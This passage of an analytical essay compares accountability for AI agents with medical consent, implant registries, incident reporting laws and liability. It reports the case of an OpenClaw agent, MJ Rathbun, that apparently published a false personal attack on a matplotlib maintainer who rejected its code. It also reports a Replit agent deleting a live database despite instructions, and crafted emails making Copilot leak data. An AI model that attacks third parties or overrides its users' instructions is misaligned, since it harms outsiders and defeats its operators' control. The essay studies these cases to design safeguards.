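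The manager's own consent is also weaker than a patient's. A surgeon with permission to replace the left hip can't decide halfway through to replace the right one too, but the agent gets permission for a result and works out the steps afterwards. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, describes an agent that gives its user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table there and books at another. The first restaurant still has the address. Similarly, the office agent might send a list of the guests' allergies to three caterers when it asks for quotes, although only one will get the job. The manager would probably have objected if asked.

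Giving an agent access to something also doesn't authorise everything the agent could do with it. Shi and DiFranzo point out that access to a shared calendar doesn't give an agent authority to cancel a colleague's meeting. But software usually checks only whether the agent has access.

Better disclosure would solve only part of this problem. Surgeons can list the main risks of a hip replacement because they have done the same operation many times. Nobody can write such a list for an agent told to "organise the open day", because the risks depend on steps the agent hasn't chosen yet. A warning that agents make mistakes is accurate but, like a consent form that says only that surgery can go wrong, it is too vague to be of much use.

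The manager may also be unable to fully withdraw her permission. If she calls off the open day, she can stop her own agent in seconds, but Jenkins and colleagues note that a withdrawal may not reach other agents, which carry on as if the permission still held, or anyone who has already stored the data. If the three caterers each passed the allergy list to two suppliers, nine firms would still have it after she stopped the office agent. She would need a record of every recipient, and each recipient would need a reason to act on her request to delete it. The guests whose allergies are on the list can't withdraw permission because they never gave it.

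### MJ Rathbun and Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who helps to maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had turned down a small change, meant to make the software faster, that the agent proposed through an account called crabby-rathbun (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*). The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw as open-source software that connects a language model to browsers, files and messaging apps, and stores information between sessions.

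Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent replied with a link to an article it had written about him. In it, the agent accused him of gatekeeping and complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

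The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the operator's account, in which the operator calls the project a kind of social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes, and to blog often about its work so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. The operator describes sending replies of five to ten words "with min supervision". When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

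The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator replied only, "you should act more professional".

OpenClaw agents have a text file, called a soul document, that describes the personality they should adopt. Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The standard file invites the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. The operator may therefore have been giving permission to an agent whose instructions had changed.

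The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. Shambaugh had no comparable protection. He had agreed to review code for matplotlib, but he had not agreed to be the subject of an article of about 1,100 words that attacked his character and included invented details.

The agent published an apology within the same session but left the attack online. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack appeared, without explaining why, and it kept trying to submit code to other projects. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive. He also asked GitHub, which hosted the account, to preserve it as a public record.

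Nobody has established who wrote the attack. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published it without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. An earlier instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives some of the evidence that the agent acted alone. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh also thinks the research and writing happened too fast for a person. But the operator is anonymous, could have sent messages at any time and may have invented the soul document.

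These odds are the judgement of Shambaugh, who was the target. 404 Media warns that people often exaggerate what agents do by themselves, and cites Moltbook, a social network for agents where humans had posed as AI. Shambaugh hadn't consented in any of the three scenarios, but the odds matter when choosing a remedy, because a safeguard against an unsupervised agent may do nothing to stop an operator who wants to hurt someone.

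### Documents that show effects but no way to object

Developers and researchers do notice that agents affect outsiders. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents (46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks) and recorded whether each clearly described particular functions and effects.

| What they looked for | Clear | Partial | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
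|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| A way to undo or repair the effect | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to challenge an action and get a review | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Only a general framework for designing AI that people can contest described a clear way to challenge an action, and it wasn't about agents. If one of these agents harmed someone, its makers could often reconstruct what had happened, but the person would have no office to complain to.

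The audit can't show how many agents on the market lack a complaints process. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative. They looked only at public documents, and a company may handle complaints through a support desk that its engineers never write about. Researchers testing how well an agent books flights have little reason to discuss appeals. One person did all the coding, with no independent check, which matters most for the "partial" column. If a second coder had accepted all the partial cases, the count for challenges would have risen from 1 to 29. Even so, a gap between 30 and 1 in the same documents is large enough to suggest that designers have thought much less about remedies for outsiders than about risks to them.

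### Medicine without individual consent

Doctors don't always ask for consent either. If a patient arrives unconscious and will die without surgery, the surgeon can operate. The D.C. Circuit limits this exception to cases where the patient can't consent and the imminent harm from doing nothing outweighs the harm the treatment could cause. Even then, the doctor should try to reach a relative if there is time.

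An office agent could have a similar exception for protecting its own user. If it finds a thief emptying the company's account at three in the morning, it could freeze the payment card without waking the manager, who can unfreeze it later. Surgeons act without consent for the good of the unconscious patient, but the agent named the former employee to promote an open day, so the exception wouldn't cover her case.

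Public health is a closer comparison, because it also affects people whom nobody could ask one by one. A city that adds fluoride to its water treats every resident, including those who object. Its authority to do so comes from elected governments, which have to give reasons and can be voted out. A company whose agent affects strangers has no such mandate. But a legislature could decide on the public's behalf what agents may do to people who haven't agreed, for example by banning agents from publishing home addresses. When effects are spread over thousands of people, such rules are more realistic than asking each person for consent.

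Some patients don't know that there is anything to consent to. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania with software that reads chest X-rays where radiologists are scarce. They argue that the software may classify patients without any clinician checking the result, and that nobody tells the patients or offers them a human review. A missed case also endangers anyone the patient goes on to infect. Brown and Yamoah rely on published accounts of these programmes and have no data from patients, so they can't say how many knew. But their cases suggest that having an identifiable patient doesn't ensure informed consent if nobody tells the patient about the software.

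### What patients understand

Consent to surgery often falls well short of what the courts describe. For *Quality of an Informed Consent Prior to a Surgical Intervention*, Kurt, Ucar and Atac (2016) questioned 400 patients at a teaching hospital in Ankara three days after their operations. Only 25.7% knew the name of the operation, and 22.7% said nobody had given them any information about it. *Knowledge and associated factors of patients toward informed consent* reports that, among 298 women who had obstetric or gynaecological surgery at an Ethiopian hospital, 3% had read the consent form and 45.3% didn't know the possible complications.

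A signed consent form is weak evidence that the patient was informed or personally agreed. *An Audit of Preoperative Informed Consent in Surgical Patients*, from Lahore, found signed forms in almost every file, but only four of 50 patients had received any information about risks. In *Perceptions and practices regarding the process of obtaining informed consent*, relatives had signed for 86 of 101 patients.

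Other hospitals do better. Of 414 patients in *Effect of informed consent on patients undergoing gastrointestinal surgery*, 94.2% could fully recall their diagnosis and 55.6% the complications. Memory is an imperfect measure of understanding, since a patient may understand a risk, accept it and forget it before a researcher asks. These figures also come from single hospitals, so they may not apply to a clinic in London or Boston. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies from several continents and found poor understanding of risks in many of them. Those studies covered people in clinical trials, but Pietrzykowski and Smilowska argue that ordinary patients probably understand no more, because doctors running a trial tend to explain things more carefully.

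A planned hip replacement offers better conditions for informed consent than most treatments. *The influence of process and patient factors on the recall of consent* compares it with urgent surgery for a broken hip. Patients awaiting the planned operation have time to talk to friends or their family doctor and to come back for a second consultation. Someone with a broken hip needs surgery quickly and may have to decide while in pain.

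It would therefore be unfair to demand that a manager understand her agent better than surgical patients understand their operations. If so few people read a form before surgery, not many will study a page of permissions for a $20 subscription. But even badly informed patients know that they are about to have surgery, and in the Ethiopian study 94% of the women knew why, so they could ask questions or refuse. The former employee can't do either, because she doesn't know that an agent is writing about her.

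### Asking the user before acts that nobody can undo

A confirmation request is the easiest substitute to build, and Dots already uses one for some purchases. Shi and DiFranzo recommend asking just before an action that is hard to reverse or affects someone else. They also want the request to state the action's exact effect, because a vague "shall I proceed?" gives the user little to judge.

Asking for consent too often defeats the purpose. Jenkins and colleagues compare frequent requests to cookie banners, which people have learned to click away without reading. Of the 1,080 actions the office agent could take in three hours, perhaps only six spend money, publish something or send a message outside the company. If the agent asks only about those six, the manager can read each request properly. If one of them shows her the announcement with the former employee's name marked, she may remember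 why the employee left.

Asking the user for approval protects third parties only as far as the user cares about them. Rathbun's operator could have read every article before publication but had told the agent not to ask. A compulsory check might have helped if the agent acted alone, as Shambaugh thinks most likely, because a human would have seen the attack before it was published. It would not have helped if the operator had ordered the attack. Because OpenClaw is open source, an operator with some technical skill could also remove the check.

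### Telling the people affected

Notice goes directly to the outsider. For the caterer, a note that software placed the order would be enough. The former employee needs more, since she would have no other reason to look at the company's website. The agent could email her two days before publication with the sentence that mentions her and a way to object. This would bring notice close to consent, because she would have a real chance to refuse.

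To notify someone the agent's action would affect, the operator has to identify that person in advance. This is feasible when the agent can search its own draft for names, but much harder when the effect is indirect. If the agent books the last free room in town, it cannot find the club that would have booked it an hour later. Notice can also cause harm, for instance if an agent checking invoices for fraud warns the supplier under suspicion.

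People should not be able to veto what others write about them. A human blogger could have criticised Shambaugh's decision without his permission, and requiring permission would suppress a lot of fair comment. It makes more sense to require consent before an agent publishes someone's private information, and to give people it criticises notice and a chance to reply. Shambaugh objects to false personal attacks that take little effort to produce and have no traceable author.

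### Identifying an action and correcting it

To complain about an action, a person must be able to identify it. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential action an identifier that connects the user's request, the permission, the action itself and the organisation responsible. A guest who finds that a caterer has her allergy details could quote the identifier and learn who sent them and why, without seeing the rest of the manager's email.

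The Rathbun case shows why the identifier has to lead to a person or company. The agent had a name, an account and a blog, and its public GitHub history let Shambaugh document its activity almost hour by hour. But that history didn't include the operator's name, and the operator withheld it even when coming forward. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them.

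Jenkins and colleagues warn that logs kept for accountability can become a form of surveillance, and they suggest showing each person only the part that concerns them. A platform could similarly keep an operator's real name confidential and release it only when someone shows evidence of harm. This would work on large websites, but not for an agent that publishes through its operator's own server.

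A right to correction gives the identifier a purpose. For the office agent, it would require a contact point open to people without an account, a deadline for a human to answer, and the power to remove a page or amend a record. The operator would also have to send the correction to everyone who received the original, such as the nine firms with the allergy list. Liability law determines whether anyone must also pay for the harm.

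One correction in Shambaugh's case worked reasonably well. The news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. He complained in a post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the false words were now part of the public record. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Unlike Rathbun's operator, Ars Technica had a reputation to lose and an editor to write to. The correction was still incomplete, because some readers took the withdrawal to mean that the whole story was false. Shambaugh therefore asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong.

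He also had advantages that most people lack, since he already knew how OpenClaw agents worked and could spend hours that same day writing a public reply. A right to correction that depends on such knowledge and free time won't help the former employee much.

Correction may also come too late for her. If her former partner sees the announcement in the hour before the company deletes it, he will know which town she lives in. The agent should have to ask her before publishing information like this, and if she doesn't answer, the announcement can go out without her name.

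## Outcome registries and the need to count uses as well as harms

If the former employee complains, the company learns that its agent published one name it shouldn't have. The company can't tell from her complaint whether the agent does this in one announcement in ten or one in 100,000. To find out, somebody has to count both the harms and the occasions when they could have happened. The second count is called exposure. Medicine has registries that collect both counts for hip implants, but for most drugs it relies on reporting systems that count only the harms.

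### How a joint registry works

When a surgeon in England fits a new hip, the hospital must send a record of the operation and the implant to the National Joint Registry. The patient can refuse to let it store her personal details, though few do. If the hip fails and she needs a second operation, known as a revision, the hospital that performs it also reports to the registry, even if it is in another city. The registry matches the two records by her NHS number, which the health service gives every patient. It can then compare the number of revisions for each type of implant with the number fitted.

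Patients join at different times, so the registry can't just divide the number of revisions by the number of operations. Suppose 2% of hip replacements need revision in their first year, and 3% of those that survive the first year need it in the second. The cumulative revision rate after two years is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%. A patient who had her operation 18 months ago counts towards the estimate for as long as the registry has followed her.

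The registry has recorded more than 4.5 million procedures since 2003, according to HQIP's *National Joint Registry Annual Report 2025* (2025). Its records are nearly complete because an automated audit, described in the National Joint Registry's *Data Completeness and quality*, compares hospitals' own files with what they submitted. Hospitals can then add missing operations. They submitted 97.7% of procedures in 2022/23, and 93.9% of 2023/24 records had an identifier that allowed linking. If both rates held in the same year, the registry could follow about 92% of patients.

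A registry records only the outcome it counts. If a hip replacement registry counts repeat operations as failures, a woman who lives with a painful hip because she dreads another operation appears in the data as a success.

### The ASR hip

Surgeons in Australia began fitting the ASR, a hip implant from the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy, in 2003. One version resurfaced the patient's own hip joint, and a conventional total replacement followed in 2004. Both had metal surfaces that moved against each other, a design manufacturers expected to wear slowly enough for younger, more active patients. But some ASR hips shed metal particles that inflamed and damaged the surrounding tissue. Australia did not require clinical evidence that a new hip was safe or effective (Graves, 2011, *What is happening with hip replacement?*), so surgeons and patients depended heavily on what the country's registry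 found later.

The registry mentioned the resurfacing version in its 2006 annual report, but the difference from other implants was not yet statistically significant. In 2007 it classed the implant as an outlier, meaning that its revision rate was more than twice the combined rate for all other resurfacing implants and that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

According to a timeline from the Parliament of Australia, Johnson & Johnson agreed in September 2007, just before that report came out, to supply the resurfacing version only to surgeons who took further training. By the following May, 15 surgeons had stopped using it and another 16 said they would continue. The regulator then spent ten months reviewing whether its own procedure for investigating implants was fair. In October 2008 the registry flagged the conventional version when surgeons combined it with one stem, the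 part that goes into the thigh bone, and a year later it flagged that version with any stem. The company withdrew both versions from Australia in December 2009.

DePuy recalled the ASR hip implant worldwide in August 2010, after new data arrived from the British registry. By then about 93,000 people had one. Roughly four years passed after the first operations before enough hips had failed to give a clear statistical warning. The worldwide recall came almost three years after that warning, and this second delay was not due to waiting for hips to fail.

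de Steiger, Hang and colleagues (2011) later calculated the Australian results five years after surgery. Of patients with the conventional ASR, 9.3% had needed a revision, compared with 3.4% of patients with other conventional hips. For resurfacing, the figures were 10.9% and 4.0%. These weren't randomised comparisons, and younger patients may wear out any hip faster. But the conventional ASR also did worse than other conventional metal-on-metal hips, and the resurfacing version did worse than other resurfacing implants, so the patients' ages probably don't explain the whole gap.

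An individual surgeon could hardly have noticed that conventional ASR hips needed revision more often than ordinary ones. With a five-year revision rate of 3.4%, a surgeon who implants 20 ordinary hips has a 50% chance of seeing at least one revision. With 20 conventional ASR hips, the surgeon still has a 14% chance of seeing none. Over 4,400 patients, however, ordinary hips would produce about 150 revisions and conventional ASR hips about 410.

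In its recall announcement, DePuy Orthopaedics said that earlier data, including national registry data, had shown the ASR performing in line with similar devices. That claim is hard to reconcile with three consecutive Australian reports. The five-year figures also understated the problem. *Framing the failure of medical implants* (Maniatopoulos, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019) cites a ten-year revision rate of 44%, whereas British guidance calls for less than 5%.

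Graves, who ran the Australian registry, considers the episode a success for the registry because its early warnings sharply reduced local use. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the drop in use after the 2007 warning supports his view. Surgeons could act on that warning because the registry published results for a named product.

### Voluntary reports and the reporting ratio

For most drugs, regulators depend on adverse event reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they suspect that a drug has caused harm. Doctors and patients usually don't have to report. The system is cheap and can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, but it misses most harms. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that, in the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. In the middle half of the studies, the figure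 ranged from 82% to 98%. At those rates, 60 reports could represent about 330 cases or 3,000. Making reports mandatory doesn't necessarily solve this, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting is required, as with reactions to vaccines.

Regulators can still learn something from incomplete reports by comparing them with one another. Suppose they have 1,000 reports about one drug, of which 30 mention liver failure, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 300 mention it. The proportional reporting ratio is

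(30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (300 ÷ 100,000) = 0.03 ÷ 0.003 = 10

Liver failure's share of reports is ten times as large for this drug as for the others. Calculating this ratio doesn't require knowing how many people took any of the drugs. Under-reporting also cancels out if doctors leave the same fraction of reactions unreported for every drug and every kind of reaction.

A rise in a drug's reporting ratio for liver failure may not mean that the drug is harming more patients. If a news story about the drug raises the number of liver failure reports from 30 to 60, the ratio rises from 10 to about 19, even with no new cases. The ratio also can't show how dangerous the drug is, because the first 30 reports could come from 10,000 patients or from ten million. Regulators treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate.

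This method could suit AI agents, since developers rarely publish how much people use their products. But it requires standard codes for products and events. Medical regulators share a dictionary of reactions, so that "liver failure" means the same thing in every report. If the people reporting on this drug had split their 30 cases evenly among three terms, the ratio for each would be only 3.3.

Agents have no such shared codes. Two managers whose agents made the same kind of mistake might report it differently, one as "leaked data" and the other as "emailed the wrong person". The product is even harder to identify, because the name on the subscription doesn't show which model was used, and Dots can use different models for different tasks. A developer could solve most of this by adding a report button that attaches the model version, the connected tools and the type of action. Companies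 would still have to agree on a list of events.

### Twice the reports and half the rate

Suppose developers receive 100 reports of wrong payments in one year and 200 in the next. If agents carried out 1 million payment tasks in the first year and 4 million in the second, the rate fell from 100 reports per million tasks to 50. A newspaper could truthfully write that reported wrong payments had doubled, even though each task was half as likely to lead to a report.

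Even that assumes people report the same share of mistakes each year. If they reported 10% in the first year and only 5% in the second, because the novelty had worn off, the real totals were 1,000 and 4,000. The true rate was then one in 1,000 in both years, so the agents hadn't improved.

Self-driving cars let us check how well news reports can substitute for a proper count. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports. From 2019 to early 2025, the database had at most four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and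 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for delays in news coverage barely raised the correlation.

Some mismatch was inevitable, because minor damage such as a scraped bumper doesn't make the news. But the database was of little use for judging whether the cars were getting safer. The number of incidents it recorded stayed roughly flat, while the rate per million miles fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

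A mile is also a better unit than a task, because tasks vary in size. One task for an office agent may be sending a single reply, and another may be arranging an open day with 140 invitations. If users start giving agents longer jobs, the rate of harm per task will rise even if the agents make no more mistakes per action. A registry should therefore report wrong payments per payment made and misdirected messages per message sent.

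### Estimating harm and exposure for chatbots

Nobody collects data on chatbot use comparable to mileage for cars, so researchers have to estimate it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this. The analyst first writes an exact question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources and then expert judgement. If even experts can't agree on the order of magnitude, the analyst gives no estimate.

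The comparison puts each risk in one of four categories, based on trends in use and in harm per use. A risk is "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use isn't falling, and "concentrating" if harm per use is rising while use falls. It is "mitigating" if use is growing but harm per use is falling, and "receding" if neither is rising. If the trends are too uncertain, the risk is "unclassifiable".

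Mengesha and colleagues' main example is Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations per year the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Incident databases were little help. After they removed duplicates and general articles from one database, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They used OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to all American chatbot users, whose number they estimated at 34 million a week at the start of 2024 and 243 million by the end of 2025. That gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

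OpenAI had also tested how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations like these. Based on those results, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in the next two months and 8% after that. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of all relevant conversations fell from 60% to about 33%.

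The result is "mitigating", even though there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations than the year before. In simulations where the harm estimates could be wrong by up to a factor of about two and the exposure estimates by about 1.5, the result stayed "mitigating" in 58.6% of runs, was unclassifiable in 31.6%, and was "escalating" in 9.8%.

Even this modest confidence may be too high. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's share of bad responses, so the fall from 60% to 33% comes mostly from the company's test results. Those tests used deliberately challenging conversations, and companion chatbots popular with teenagers may behave quite differently from ChatGPT. An independent count of harm, perhaps from a survey of users, would make the comparison much stronger.

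The method is still useful in practice because it shows which missing number matters most. For the office agent, the question might be what share of the payments that agents make for American small businesses each quarter goes to the wrong supplier. An outsider could perhaps estimate the number of wrong payments from complaints, but only developers and payment companies know the total number of payments.

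Deliberate attacks are even harder to count. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Emails with hidden instructions for an agent pose the same problem.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The first large collection of AI agent incidents, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), appeared in September 2026. It draws on incident databases, security advisories, court records, news reports and other sources. Merging duplicates reduced 602 candidates to 487 records from 2022 to 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation.

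The registry separates realised harm from harm that somebody only showed to be possible. In one record, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. This counts as realised harm. In another, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but this doesn't count as realised harm because nobody documented any harm to a customer.

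| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that somebody disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

The 38% share of records that involve harm depends on what people choose to publish, so it doesn't measure how often agents cause harm or what share of all incidents do harm. The largest source is a single security researcher's website, and excluding the ten largest sources raises the share of realised harm in the main group of records from 24% to 40%. Companies seldom announce that a safeguard worked. One record may also cover a single victim or a campaign with thousands.

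Comparisons within the registry can mislead in the same way. In the main group, realised harm appears in 8% of records about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This gap overstates the evidence against autonomy because the records on assistants are mostly researchers' warnings, while those on autonomous agents include many more real events. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole catalogue for this difference, the shares were 42% and 45%. They say the registry can't give failure rates because it doesn't count the agents in use or the tasks they completed. In medicine, it would be called a collection of case reports rather than a registry.

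Case reports can still show what tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 security tests for agents. They divide the places where an agent can go wrong or be attacked into 12 "surfaces", such as browser agents, memory stores and plug-ins. The tests cover only three of these, and all involve an attacker who hides instructions in something the agent reads. An agent could pass every test and still delete data by itself, as Replit's did, or publish a personal attack unprompted, as MJ Rathbun may have done.

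Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, and they disclose this conflict of interest. It could have influenced which events they collected and how they labelled them, though a company selling protection against attackers gains little from drawing attention to failures that involve no attacker. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check wasn't independent. Kumar and colleagues planned a correction process outside their employer's control, but it wasn't running when they completed the catalogue.

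### Who has to report AI incidents

Several laws now require companies to report AI incidents, though mostly very serious ones.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible fixes | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; in force since August 2025 |
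| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Usually within 15 days; main high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; in force since January 2026 |
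| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | A new state office for digital innovation | 72 hours; in force from 1 January 2027 |

A European amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay applies to the chapter containing the high-risk requirements. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it depends on those rules to determine which systems are high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before they start.

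The amendment also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An agent such as Dots would therefore fall under the AI Office, while an agent that a software firm builds on someone else's model would generally stay with national authorities.

The American laws cover models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. New York's law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers a loss of control that injures anyone, and model thefts that lead to injury or death, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)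 gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

If the office agent emails the customer list to a competitor, neither American law requires a report. Article 73 doesn't either, because it covers high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and organising an open day isn't one. European data protection law may require the company to report the leak, but to a different authority.

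The reports will also be hard to learn from. New York exempts them from its public records law, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody in the EU has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials recognise when two states had seen the same fault, but it would not help a manager choosing an agent.

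None of these reporting duties requires a company to state how many tasks its agents carried out, so even if every company complied, we couldn't calculate how often incidents occur per task. Bommasani and colleagues, in a report requested by California's governor, suggest filling this gap by having companies that host models regularly publish how many users and queries they serve. They also recommend requiring developers to report harms and letting users report them voluntarily, starting with a narrow list of harms so that trivial reports don't bury the important ones.

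### Logs that record every action

Uses would be much easier to count in an agent registry than in a hip registry. Hospital staff have to fill in a record for each operation, but software can automatically log every email, payment and file change as it happens, along with the time and the model version.

Data would also accumulate much faster. As in the clinical trial calculation, detecting that a failure rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 tasks with each version. If 100,000 companies each gave an agent 50 tasks a day, and half of them used each version, the developer would have enough data in about 15 minutes. The Australian registry needed four years to identify the ASR. This speed matters when a model may be replaced several times within months, but it is possible only for failures that the log shows immediately.

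A useful registry would need to record later events, outside the log, that suggest an action went wrong, much as hip registries record revisions, or repeat operations. For an office agent, the company might reverse a payment or take down a page within a week. These signals are imperfect, since a customer may have changed her mind. Hip registries face the same problem, because surgeons sometimes operate again for reasons unrelated to the implant.

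Privacy is a serious obstacle because an office agent's log may contain salaries, medical appointments and messages from people who never agreed to be monitored. When patients refuse to share their details, the British hip registry records only the operation and the implant. An agent registry could similarly store only the date, the version, the type of action and a code. Its staff could then count messages, but they would have to ask the operator for the original to find out whether one went to the wrong person.

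Companies will also object that usage figures and failure rates are trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues suggest giving sensitive commercial information to the government in confidence, which would let officials calculate rates. But a manager can't avoid a bad agent if only officials know which one it is, whereas the Australian surgeons who abandoned the ASR had a warning that named the implant.

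The records are usually split among several companies as well. When the office agent pays a caterer, the developer has the model's output, the software firm has its instructions, the bank has the payment record and the caterer has the complaint. The identifier that Shi and DiFranzo propose for each action could connect these records, as the NHS number connects hip records, but only if every company passed it on. Roughly 94% of British hip records can be linked. If each of four companies passed on the identifier for 94% of tasks, only 78% of tasks would be traceable from start to finish. Someone who runs an open-source agent on a private server may keep no log, or may not share the log they keep.

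Even complete logs don't record harm that happens elsewhere. The log entry for the open day announcement would show that the agent published the page successfully, whether the former employee was delighted to see her name or had to move house because of it. A hip patient whose implant fails usually goes to a hospital, which has to report the operation, but the former employee has no equivalent institution to go to.

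A registry could look for such harms by randomly sampling, say, 1,000 completed tasks each month and contacting the people affected, including suppliers and anyone named in published text. If five of those tasks had caused harm, the estimated rate would be 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 1.2%. This rate wouldn't depend on who chose to complain. But if a harm occurs once in 100,000 tasks, the sample would have only a 1% chance of including a case.

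## Liability and the need for someone who can be held responsible

If a former employee has to move house because of an AI agent's work, a survey of the people affected might record the move, but liability law can make someone pay for it. The prospect of paying also gives surgeons, hospitals and manufacturers a reason to take care. Both effects depend on the injured person finding someone a court can hold responsible.

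### What a patient has to prove

Suppose the woman with the new hip wakes up unable to lift her foot because the surgeon has damaged a nerve. To win a malpractice claim, she has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is usually easy to prove, since a surgeon who accepts a patient owes her a legal duty of care.

She must then show that the surgeon breached this duty by falling below the standard of care, meaning what a competent member of the profession would have done. A careful surgeon can also damage a nerve, so the injury alone proves little. Other surgeons therefore testify about how they would have done the operation.

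To prove causation, she has to show that competent surgery would probably have spared her the injury. If an old back problem had already injured the nerve, she loses even if the surgeon was careless. Damage means a harm that the law compensates, such as pain, lost wages or the cost of care. A surgeon who makes a careless mistake and corrects it before it causes harm owes nothing, though a licensing board could still discipline him.

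### Surgeon, hospital and manufacturer

A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. But many American surgeons aren't hospital employees, so a patient suing the hospital may have to show that it was negligent too, for example by letting a surgeon with a known bad record operate.

An implant's manufacturer is liable for defects. It must also disclose the implant's risks, but under the learned intermediary rule, which most American states follow, it must warn the doctor rather than the patient. The doctor knows the patient and can judge whether the risk matters for her. If the manufacturer told surgeons that a joint wears out quickly in heavy patients and a surgeon ignored the warning, the patient's claim is against the surgeon. The rule doesn't protect a manufacturer that hid the risk from surgeons or made the joint badly.

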